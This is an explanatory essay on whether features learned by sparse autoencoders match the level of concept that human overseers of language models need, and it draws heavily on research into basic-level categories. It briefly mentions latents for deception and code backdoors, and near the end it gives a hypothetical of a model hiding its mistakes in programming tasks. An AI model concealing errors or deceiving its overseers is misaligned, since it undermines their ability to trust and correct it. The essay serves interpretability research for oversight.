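# Do features found by unsupervised dictionary learning match the level of concept that human oversight needs?

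## What is a learned feature, and what does its granularity mean?

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking down the internal activity of a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Dictionary learning rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few recurring parts, drawn from a stock of thousands or millions. The methods are unsupervised, meaning that researchers don't specify the parts in advance but inspect them afterwards and try to work out what each one stands for. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. If some parts stand for deception, or for a security flaw in code, then someone overseeing a model could check what is happening inside it as well as what it writes.

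Whether learned features help human oversight depends partly on how well they fit human categories. *Granularity* means how general or specific a category is. People can call the same creature a robin, a bird or an animal, but they prefer one of these levels, which psychologists call the basic level. The features an algorithm learns may not be at that level. They could be narrower or broader than the categories an overseer thinks in, or they could group things in ways that no language has a word for.

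### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an *activation*.

A single neuron, which supplies one number in the list that makes up an activation, often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret an activation one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Inception v1, an older image model, has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

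The usual explanation for mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. In their example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words,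 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Lower loss is better, so training favours the neuron that mixes A with B.

Some researchers doubt that such neurons combine unrelated concepts. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report Nick Cammarata's argument that the cat-and-car neuron detects one shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, the neuron seems mixed only because English has no word for that shape.

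Dictionary learning looks at directions instead of single neurons. An activation with *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all *n* numbers. The linear representation hypothesis holds that features are directions, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the features present:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *x* is the activation, *b* is a constant offset, *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and *fᵢ* is the strength of that feature on this input. As a made-up example, *x* on the word "robins" might be 2.1 times a bird direction plus 0.8 times a plural direction plus some remainder.

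The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers all features, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples: language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak form, which covers only some features, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their cases shows that the result can depend on which feature is tested. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of whether a stone was black or white was only 62 to 75% accurate, while a readout of "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The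 model tracked the board, but it classified stones as "mine" or "yours", whereas a human spectator would classify them as black or white.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, someone still has to find them. Most researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on stored activations from the larger model. Its encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

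where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* is one *latent*, and a latent is active on an input when its entry is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one latent, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, the same form that the linear hypothesis gives to the activation itself. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise, on average over millions or billions of activations,

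$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Counting the active latents would be the more natural penalty, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the count changes only in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The penalty therefore uses the sum of the latents' sizes instead. Researchers also usually fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise training could shrink all the entries of *z* and stretch the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without turning any latent off. A popular variant, the Top-K SAE, has no penalty term. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring latents on each input, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only the reconstruction error.

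*Dictionary size*, or width, is the number of latents in a dictionary. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. In all three, L0 was below 300, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Nominal size can overstate how many latents are in use, since roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens.

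Neither term of the loss refers to human concepts. Training uses no concept labels, and splitting birds into twenty species affects the loss only through reconstruction error and sparsity. Any agreement with human categories has to come indirectly, from the data and from what the larger model learned from them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that researchers cannot infer such agreement from an SAE's design or from good reconstruction, and have to measure it.

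### From latent to label

After training, a latent has a number but no name. The one that Templeton and colleagues call "Golden Gate Bridge" is number 31,164,353 in their largest dictionary. To name a latent, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate it most strongly and describes what they share. The exact procedure varies. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a language model ten documents on which the latent is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it is not. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the labelling model the five strongest contexts from a collection of 1.5 billion tokens, along with the words that the latent makes more or less likely to come next, and allows it to answer "Uninterpretable". The strongest contexts in that study were often near-copies of one another, which biased the labels towards their shared literal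 wording.

A label based on a latent's strongest activations can be narrower than the range of inputs on which the latent is active. If a latent is active on all animals but most strongly on robins, a reader shown its top twenty examples will see only robins and label it "robins". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls a label a hypothesis. It needs testing on new examples, including near misses. For a latent labeled "birds", a fair test would include penguins, on which it should be active, and bats, on which it should not.

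### Too fine, too coarse, or cut differently

Zhang and colleagues make such comparisons exact by measuring the overlap between two sets of inputs, those to which the human concept applies and those on which the latent is active. *Precision* is the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the concept. *Recall* is the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high.

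Suppose a test set of 1,000 sentences, each about one thing. A hundred are about birds, and 20 of those are about robins. Another 300 are about other animals, of which 40 concern bats and butterflies. Forty are about aeroplanes, and the rest are about furniture, weather and so on. An overseer wants a latent for *bird*, and the dictionary might hold any of these:

| Latent is active on | Active sentences | Of these, about birds | Precision | Recall | F1 |
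|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all birds | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| robins only | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| all animals | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| things with wings | 160 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The robin latent is too fine, so it has perfect precision but low recall. The animal latent is too coarse, so it has perfect recall but low precision. The wing latent includes aeroplanes, bats and butterflies, and misses 20 sentences about penguins, kiwis and other birds that hardly seem winged, which lowers both its precision and its recall. It still has the best F1 of the three faulty latents, although it is the only one that doesn't match any level in the ordinary series from robin to bird to animal. An overseer can't identify the kind of mismatch from a single score. Even precision and recall together leave some doubt, because a merely noisy latent could have the same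 precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.80 as the wing latent. Someone has to check whether the errors have anything in common. Low recall can also occur when a latent for birds in general fails on robins because a robin latent fires on them instead, which researchers call feature absorption.

A dictionary can represent a concept even when no single latent matches it well. If five latents each cover a different 20 of the bird sentences, each has a recall of 0.20, but together they have a recall of 1.00. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a game-playing agent, measures recall in this pooled way, counting a case as covered if at least one sufficiently precise latent is active. Klotz and colleagues build such groups step by step for human-annotated attributes in images. When they choose each member, they give precision more weight than recall, because other members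 can supply missing cases but cannot remove false ones. Latents that are too broad can instead be intersected. Requiring the animal latent and the wing latent to be active together leaves 120 sentences, 80 of them about birds, and raises precision to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues study such intersections. Both methods require the overseer to know which latents to combine.

The scores also depend on the test set. On a birdwatching forum with 100 sentences about birds and only ten about other animals, the animal latent's precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.91, and it would look like a bird latent. Zhang and colleagues found a real case of this in 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter. Most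 were wider, with a general pattern something like "this letter near the start". The one for *b*, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A written rule for the *b* latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55, which shows that a latent can pass a reasonable test under the wrong description. The 5% doesn't estimate how often latents match concepts in general, because spelling is a narrow subject and the 70% threshold rules out latents that are too fine before the comparison begins.

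Published checks have tended to cover precision better than recall. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activated a latent fitted its label. This does not measure how often the latent stays inactive on text that fits. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for such misses by having language models write new texts that resembled a latent's activating examples, then checking whether the latent was active on them. Many latents that looked interpretable often stayed inactive, and the average activation rate fell as dictionaries grew, across seven varieties of SAE. Scores can also be too high by chance, because a dictionary of a million latents offers a million chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets by the same procedure.

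### What oversight asks of latents

How much each kind of mismatch matters depends on the job. An overseer watching for a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, needs latents that together cover every form of it, so recall matters most. A latent for one pathogen is too narrow, like a latent for robins when the concept is birds, and would miss requests about other pathogens. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, backdoors in code and dangerous content, though they caution that knowing about lies is different from lying. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering dangers that nobody has listed. In that case there is no human concept to compute recall against, and a latent is useful if a person who reads the inputs that activate it can recognise what they share. To follow a model's reasoning on a single input,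 researchers draw a circuit, a graph in which latents can serve as the nodes and arrows show how one affects the next on the way to the answer. Each latent's label then has to fit its effects as well as its causes, a condition that Bricken and colleagues set for any useful decomposition. If a model writes that some creature lays eggs because it is a bird, the bird step is missing from a graph with only an animal latent and hard to find in one with twenty species latents.

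## Which level of category do people prefer, and why?

An overseer might want a *bird* latent because twenty species latents would be too many and an *animal* latent too vague. Psychologists have studied this preference for fifty years. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) established it with twelve experiments, reported in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. Rosch's group argued that the world already has structure, whereas many anthropologists and psychologists at the time thought of it as a continuum that each culture divides in its own way. In their view, the structure exists because attributes come in clusters. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Some categories follow these clusters better than others, and the group expected the best ones to lie at a single level of each taxonomy.

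### Attributes, movements and shapes

In the first experiment, 200 psychology students listed attributes for 90 object names from nine taxonomies. Each taxonomy had one superordinate (such as furniture), three categories at the expected basic level (table, lamp, chair) and six subordinates (such as kitchen chair and living room chair). Each student saw nine names, all at the same level, and had about a minute and a half for each. Twenty students worked on each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then marked the levels at which each attribute was true, and the researchers corrected a count only where all seven agreed.

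These are the corrected numbers of shared attributes at each level. The figures for the two lower levels are averages over the categories in that taxonomy.

| Taxonomy | Superordinate | Expected basic level | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
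| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

In the first six taxonomies, moving from the superordinate to the basic level adds about seven attributes on average, and moving from the basic to the subordinate level adds fewer than two. For example, pieces of furniture have no listed attributes in common. Chairs have legs, a seat and a back, and people sit on them, but no further attributes are listed for kitchen chairs.

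In the last three rows, the supposed superordinates behaved like basic categories. The students gave ten attributes for *tree*, eight for *fish* and fourteen for *bird*, and had little to add for maples or trout. This surprised Rosch and colleagues, who had expected *maple*, *trout* and *sparrow* to be basic because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that the first plant names to appear in a language are at roughly this level, the biological genus. They suspected that their city-dwelling students didn't know what sets a maple apart from an oak, which would mean that the preferred level shifts with expertise.

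The researchers found the same pattern in movements and shapes as in lists of attributes. Students described the muscle movements they make when they use an object. Their descriptions shared one movement for furniture in general, an average of 11.7 for tables, lamps and chairs, and 12.3 for the subordinates of those categories. To compare shapes, the researchers traced the outlines of photographed objects, scaled them to the same area and laid one over another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, members of the same basic category overlapped more than members of the same superordinate did. Members of the same subordinate overlapped more still, but the increase was much smaller. The researchers also drew the average of two outlines and asked students to identify it. Students gave the right basic name for 78% of the averages made from two objects of the same basic category, such as two chairs. When the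 two objects came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students did no better than chance at picking the superordinate, unless they could still recognise one of the originals.

### Recognition and naming

The remaining experiments tested how people use the categories. Forty-five students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. When they matched, responses averaged 535 milliseconds for a basic name, 591 for a superordinate and 659 for a subordinate. In another task, a picture appeared for a fifth of a second behind a patterned mask, and students had to say which side of the card it was on. They were right 81% of the time without a cue and 90% of the time after hearing the basic name. The subordinate name helped about as much (88%), and the superordinate name didn't help (69%).

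The preference was strongest in free naming. Students wrote names under pictures of the objects, and 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were basic-level names. Some students had a packet with all 54 pictures, in which only a subordinate name could distinguish the kitchen chair from the living room chair. They still used the basic name 530 times out of 540. In a follow-up test, students generally knew the other names, except those of some trees and fish. So the basic level is partly a default that people use even when it doesn't distinguish the objects in front of them.

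Children showed the preference early. Three-year-olds were asked which two of three pictures were the same kind of thing. They chose correctly 99% of the time when the pair came from one basic category, such as two cats shown with a car, and 55% of the time when the pair shared only a superordinate category. Guessing would give 33%. American Sign Language had fewer fixed signs for objects than English had words, so researchers could use it to test which category names a language can do without. Outside the biological taxonomies, it had signs for 90% of the basic categories, 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates.

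Most of these participants were American students and all the categories were of concrete things, so Rosch and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. Abstract concepts such as *causality* and *democracy* have no shape, and people have no set of muscle movements for using them. The same is true of much that an overseer of a language model looks for, such as deception. The part of the theory that might apply to abstract categories is its general account of why one level is better than others.

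### Prediction against economy

According to that account, people want to predict as much as possible about a thing from its category, which favours many narrow categories. They also want to ignore differences that don't matter for their purposes, which favours a few broad ones. The basic level is the broadest level at which categories still match the clusters of attributes. For example, people can predict little about an object from knowing that it is furniture, but much more from knowing that it is a chair. Knowing that it is a kitchen chair adds little and requires them to track an extra distinction.

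Rosch and colleagues regard this principle as universal, but not the categories it produces, because environments differ and so do the attributes people notice. The categories also depend on the perceiver's senses and body. A dog can smell differences that people can't, so it can form different clusters. By the same reasoning, a network trained only on text might group chairs differently from a person who has sat on them.

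Members of a category also differ in *typicality*, which is how good an example of the category people judge them to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked students to list the attributes of items that other people had already rated for typicality. The more typical members shared more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with neighbouring categories. Attributes therefore cluster most around the typical members of a category, roughly as they cluster most at the basic level of a taxonomy.

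Typicality complicates the counts in the table above. The judges accepted flying and chirping as attributes of *bird*, although penguins do neither. Rosch and colleagues concluded that students and judges had been thinking of typical birds. In the earlier study of typicality, all twenty members of a superordinate category had virtually no attributes in common, although the five most typical members had many. The group also predicted that people would treat very atypical members as basic categories, and recognise a penguin as a penguin before recognising it as a bird. A human concept therefore does not give a yes-or-no standard for a latent to match. A *bird* latent that responds weakly to penguins may be faulty, or it may resemble how people think of birds.

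### Measuring how useful a category is

To test the account on new taxonomies, researchers needed a formula that picks out the basic level from a table of attributes. Rosch's group proposed *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has an attribute, P(c|f). For example, having wings is a good cue to being a bird. The group added up the cue validities of a category's attributes and expected the total to be highest at the basic level. Gregory Murphy found a flaw in this measure in 1982, which Corter and Gluck (1992) describe in *Explaining Basic Categories*. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. Cue validity can never fall as a category gets broader, so it favours the most general level.

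The reverse measure is *category validity*, the probability that a thing has an attribute given its category, P(f|c). Douglas Medin showed in 1983 that it has the opposite flaw of generally favouring the most specific level, because narrow categories vary less. For example, a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general, because *bird* includes penguins.

Corter and Gluck began instead from what categories are for. Suppose a person has to guess whether an object has attribute *f*, and knows only how common the attribute is. Experiments on probability learning suggest that people match their guesses to the frequencies, so they guess "yes" with probability P(f). The object has the attribute with probability P(f) as well, and the guess is independent of the fact. The chance of correctly guessing that the attribute is present is therefore P(f)². If the person learns that the object belongs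 to category *c*, the chance becomes P(f|c)². An object belongs to *c* with probability P(c), so the expected improvement over all attributes is

$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_f \left[P(f\mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\right]$$

*Category utility* is high for common categories that make their members' attributes easier to predict. In Corter and Gluck's example, a third of newspapers are tabloids. All newspapers use black ink, so knowing that a paper is a tabloid doesn't help anyone guess the colour of its ink. But 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers, so the category's utility is 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or 0.15.

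A small made-up taxonomy shows how the formula can favour the middle level. It has eight equally common kinds of object: kitchen chairs, living room chairs, kitchen tables, desks, sports cars, sedans, city buses and coaches. These pair up into four basic categories (chairs, tables, cars and buses), which pair up into two superordinate ones (furniture and vehicles). Each kind has one attribute of its own, each basic category has three, and each superordinate category has one. That makes 22 attributes in all, and each object has five of them.

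Without knowing the category, the squared probabilities add up to

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + 12\left(\tfrac14\right)^2 + 8\left(\tfrac18\right)^2 = 1.375$$

If the object is a chair, four attributes are certain (one for furniture and three for chairs), and two more, one for each kind of chair, have a probability of one half. The squared probabilities add up to 4 + 2 × ¼ = 4.5. Chairs are a quarter of all objects, so their category utility is ¼ × (4.5 − 1.375), or 0.78. For furniture, one attribute is certain, six have a probability of one half and four have a probability of one quarter. The squared probabilities add up to 2.75, so the utility is ½ × (2.75 − 1.375), or 0.69. For a kitchen chair, all five of its attributes are certain, but only one object in eight is a kitchen chair, so the utility is ⅛ × (5 − 1.375), or 0.45.

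The next table compares category utility with the two older measures, averaged over the attributes found in each category.

| Category | Share of objects | Average cue validity | Average category validity | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 1/2 | **1.00** | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Chair | 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | **0.78** |
| Kitchen chair | 1/8 | 0.55 | **1.00** | 0.45 |

Cue validity is highest for furniture, category validity for kitchen chairs, and category utility for chairs. Gregory Jones made an intermediate proposal, which was to multiply the two validities. In this example, the products summed over attributes are 5.0 for furniture and 4.5 for chairs, so the broad category still scores highest.

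Chairs score higher than furniture on category utility only if the sum covers all 22 attributes, including those that chairs lack, because learning that something is a chair also rules out wheels. If the sum covered only the attributes found among a category's members, furniture would narrowly win, by 1.03 to 1.01. Each basic category also needs a cluster of attributes. With one attribute per basic category instead of three, furniture wins by 0.44 to 0.41.

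Corter and Gluck show that category utility is close to a measure from information theory. Replacing each squared probability with P log P makes the formula give the average reduction in uncertainty about an object's attributes, and the two versions rank categories almost identically. Computer scientists have also used category utility as a training objective. Douglas Fisher's COBWEB program (1987) groups unlabeled objects by searching for the division with the highest average utility. The loss function of an SAE does not include this objective.

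### Do parts explain the basic level?

Category utility treats all attributes alike. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, sorted the attributes in the lists from Rosch's laboratory by type and found that parts, such as handles, legs and stems, dominate at the basic level. For man-made objects and fruit, parts made up 20% of the attributes of superordinates, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. The contrast was sharper for plants and animals. In students' uncorrected lists, parts were 25% of the attributes for *plant* and *animal*, 70% for categories such as *tree* and *bird*, and 46% for particular species and varieties. Students also thought of parts early, with 71% of the parts at the basic level appearing in the first half of the list.

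Tversky and Hemenway argue that parts explain why so many different tests identify the same preferred level. A part has both an appearance and a use, as a handle is long and thin and is for grasping. Parts largely determine an object's shape, and people direct most of their movements at parts, so things with the same parts look alike and are handled in the same ways. People then name the divisions they already see and act on. Different basic categories tend to have different parts, while subordinates of the same category, such as desk lamps and floor lamps, mostly share their parts and differ in other ways.

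Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, used invented categories to test whether people need shared parts to form a basic category. One set consisted of coloured rectangles that differed in size, colour, edge and surface pattern, and had almost no parts. The categories formed three levels, with most of the distinguishing attributes at the middle one, and people were still fastest at that level. In another set, invented tools in the same middle-level category had the same parts, but each broader category had its own colours, sizes and textures. The advantage of the middle level disappeared. Participants took 881 milliseconds to confirm a middle-level name and 854 to confirm a broader one, which is not a reliable difference.

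Murphy concludes that shared parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. Natural categories have shared parts because of how real objects are built, although human vision may also be quick to pick parts out. Murphy acknowledges that artificial stimuli are much simpler than real objects, but the result still makes a basic level more plausible for things that have no shape. Murphy cites studies that found one for events, personality types and computer programs. These are closer than furniture is to what an overseer of a language model has to classify.

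### Why languages name the categories they do

Category utility rates one category at a time, but a language needs a whole set of names. In *Kinship Categories Across Languages Reflect General Communicative Principles*, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012) asked whether such sets are efficient. A language with a single word for all relatives would be easy to learn, but listeners would rarely know who the speaker meant. A separate word for every relative would be clear but hard to remember. Kemp and Regier scored the kinship terms of several hundred languages on complexity, measured by the rules needed to define the terms, and on informativeness, measured by how uncertain the listener remained. They compared these real systems with many possible ones. The real systems were close to the best available trade-off, so a language could hardly become more informative without becoming more complex.

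Noga Zaslavsky, Kemp, Regier and Naftali Tishby (2018), in *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution*, stated the trade-off in terms of information. A speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, from which the listener tries to work out the colour. An efficient way of naming minimises

$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

Here *M* is what the speaker has in mind, *W* is the word and *U* is the actual colour. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity carries about another. The left-hand term measures the complexity of the vocabulary, and the right-hand term measures how accurately words convey colours. β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. As β rises, the vocabulary goes from a few broad colour terms to many narrow ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues examined colour naming in English and 110 languages from the World Color Survey, and found that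 all of them came close to the theoretical limit. The languages differed in how many terms they used, and so in the β that fitted them best.

On this account, no single granularity is best, because each value of β has its own efficient vocabulary. This fits Rosch's view that categories vary even though the principle behind them is universal. The theory explains which distinctions a language marks with words, but it doesn't by itself explain why a speaker who knows *furniture*, *chair* and *kitchen chair* nearly always says "chair". Its predictions also depend on an estimate of how often people need to talk about each thing.

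### How well do the measures predict what people do?

Corter and Gluck tested category utility on Rosch's data for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, which contain nine basic categories. All nine scored higher than their superordinates and subordinates. This was an easy test, because every object in the calculation belonged to the superordinate. Learning that an object was furniture, for example, added no information, so the superordinate scored zero by construction. When Corter and Gluck added an invented rival superordinate, the measure favored the basic level for only five of the nine, failing for the drum and all three fruits. It favored the basic level for apples and peaches again when Corter and Gluck assumed that the rival shared two of fruit's attributes. The result therefore depends on which alternatives a category is compared with, and nobody has a complete list of the alternatives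 people have in mind.

Laboratory categories avoid this problem, since the experimenter knows every object and attribute. In all four artificial taxonomies that Corter and Gluck examined, category utility was highest at the level where people were fastest, although in one of them another level tied with it. It was less successful at ranking the other levels. In an experiment by Murphy and Edward Smith, people took 678 milliseconds to verify middle-level names, 723 for the narrowest and 879 for the broadest. Category utility for these levels was 0.47, 0.30 and 0.31, so it identifies the fastest level but does not predict the large gap between the other two.

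The sharpest criticism of category utility comes from *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2000), which compares it with the paper's own model, SLIP. SLIP predicts how quickly people categorise an object from the number of attributes they have to check and how easy each check is. Students learned categories of objects built from simple three-dimensional shapes. In one taxonomy, each broad category was defined by a combination of two shapes, both of which also appeared in other broad categories, while each narrow category had a shape of its own. Category utility was higher for the broad categories (0.33 against 0.25), but the students were faster with the narrow ones (948 milliseconds against 1,240), presumably because they had to check one shape instead of two. Across seven such comparisons, category utility predicted the pattern of response times in four and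 SLIP in all seven.

Gosselin and Schyns designed these taxonomies to isolate the two factors in their model, so the score of seven out of seven is weak evidence of how often SLIP would win on everyday categories. They also gave a more general warning about earlier evidence. In the 22 published experiments they collected, people were usually fastest at the middle level and slowest at the lowest, so a model that always predicted this order, whatever the categories, would be right 58% of the time.

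They also argue that category utility favors broad categories, and the furniture example supports this. Kitchen chairs and the other narrow kinds have one attribute each. They would each need more than 22 to score higher than chairs and tables, because P(c) halves with every step down the taxonomy. Murphy reports that experts can be as quick with narrow categories as with basic ones, but experts are unlikely to have learned that many new attributes for each kind. Corter and Gluck themselves say that the formula ignores how noticeable an attribute is, and they suggest giving attributes different weights.

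Other researchers doubt that a category's level determines how quickly people classify things. People are often quicker to classify a scene as natural or man-made than as a beach or a desert, which reverses the usual advantage of the basic level. Researchers at Brown University (2015) used a computational model to score how discriminable each image was for a given task. Volunteers were faster and more accurate on higher-scoring images, so some differences between levels may only reflect how hard the pictures are to tell apart. Connell and Lynott, with colleagues at Lancaster University, object that the traditional explanations fit poorly with newer theories of concepts, which emphasise perception, action and the statistics of word use.

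All the measures also take a list of attributes as given. Tversky and Hemenway noticed that students listed "trunk" for *tree* but tended to leave it out for particular trees, although they knew that pines have trunks. For a pine they were more likely to mention needles, because they listed what distinguishes a thing from others at the same level. The raw lists therefore reflect the categories they are supposed to explain, and the judges' corrections only partly undo this. Murphy and Medin have argued that people's theories about the world determine which attributes seem relevant. The category utility of a latent would likewise depend on which attributes of the text a researcher chooses to count.

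## Is the level people prefer the level an overseer needs?

One participant in Rosch's experiments was an aeroplane mechanic, who answered questions about aeroplanes quite differently from everyone else. An overseer who audits language models for a living is more like the mechanic, so the categories that ordinary people prefer may not be the ones the overseer needs.

### What experts do differently

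In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) studied members of local bird-watching and dog clubs, all with at least ten years' experience. Each of their three experiments had 12 bird experts and 12 dog experts. No participant was an expert on both animals, so each could serve as an expert on one and a novice on the other.

In the first experiment, participants had two minutes to list the attributes of each category. Tanaka and Taylor ignored any attribute that a person had already given for a broader category, so "has wings" counted for *bird* but not again for *robin*. In their own field, people added almost as much about particular species or breeds as about birds or dogs in general, but outside it they added much less about species or breeds. The extra knowledge reflected what each group pays attention to. Bird experts listed an average of 5.1 new behaviours for each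 bird species, such as where it lives and how it feeds, while dog experts listed 3.2. Dog experts listed only slightly more new behaviours for each dog breed than bird experts did (2.5 against 2.0).

In the second experiment, participants named pictures as quickly as they could. They used subordinate names 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of the time outside it. The third experiment repeated Rosch's task of matching names to pictures. These are the average response times, in milliseconds, when the name was correct:

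| Participants and pictures | Subordinate name | Basic name | Superordinate name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

Both groups were about as fast with subordinate names as with basic ones in their own field, but about 90 milliseconds slower with subordinate names outside it.

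Tanaka and Taylor conclude that the subordinate level had become easier for experts to use, not that the basic level had moved. Even for a dog expert, *dog* is still the broadest category whose members have a similar shape. Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis likewise found in 1997 that the original basic level kept its status among experts. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, distinguish a structural basic level, which depends on how things in the world resemble one another, from a psychological one, which depends on the observer's experience and aims. On either account, experts gain a more specific level and keep the basic level they share with everyone else.

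Experience alone didn't determine how people named things. Bird experts used subordinate names for 74% of the birds, but dog experts used them for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor attribute the difference to what the two groups do. Bird-watching largely consists of telling species apart, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed dogs of one or two kinds and seldom have to identify other breeds.

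### Naming and generalising

Overseers also have to generalise. If a model hides its mistakes in one kind of programming task, they must decide whether to expect the same in other programming tasks, or in everything the model does. Researchers in folk biology, the study of how people understand plants and animals, have compared the level people use for naming with the level they use for generalising.

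Berlin and Rosch found different preferred levels for plants, and the difference also appears among children. Tanaka and Philibert describe a 1978 study by Janet Dougherty in which Tzeltal Maya children in Mexico named plants at the level of *oak*, while American city children named them at the level of *tree*.

In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) asked whether inferences follow the same pattern. They told students at Northwestern University, for example, that all trout have a certain enzyme, and asked how likely it was that all fish have it. Itzaj Maya villagers in Guatemala, who know the surrounding rainforest well, answered similar questions about diseases. Both groups generalised confidently up to the level of *oak* and were much less confident above it. If inference followed naming, only the Itzaj would have stopped at *oak*, and the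 students would have generalised confidently up to *tree*.

*Generic Species and Basic Levels* (Atran, Estin and colleagues, 1997) reports the same result for 12 Itzaj and 21 young people from Michigan. The questions covered five ranks, from varieties such as the spotted sugar maple up to all plants or all animals. Whether the conclusion was about a category broader than the *oak* level accounted for 37% of the variation in the Itzaj's answers and about 20% in the Michigan group's. No other division between ranks accounted for more than 7%. The Michigan group also showed a smaller second drop above *tree*, the level at which Americans know most about plants.

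The students knew little about oaks, so they can't have relied on facts about them. Coley and colleagues suggest that the students relied on language. English has a simple word for an oak but only compounds, such as "red oak", for the kinds below it, and people expect things that share a simple name to have hidden properties in common. Atran and colleagues put more weight on an assumption they consider universal, that each kind at this level has an underlying essence that causes its typical properties. In both explanations, the students named plants at one level and generalised at another. Coley and colleagues conclude that the differences are too complex to explain by a single basic level that is higher in some cultures than in others.

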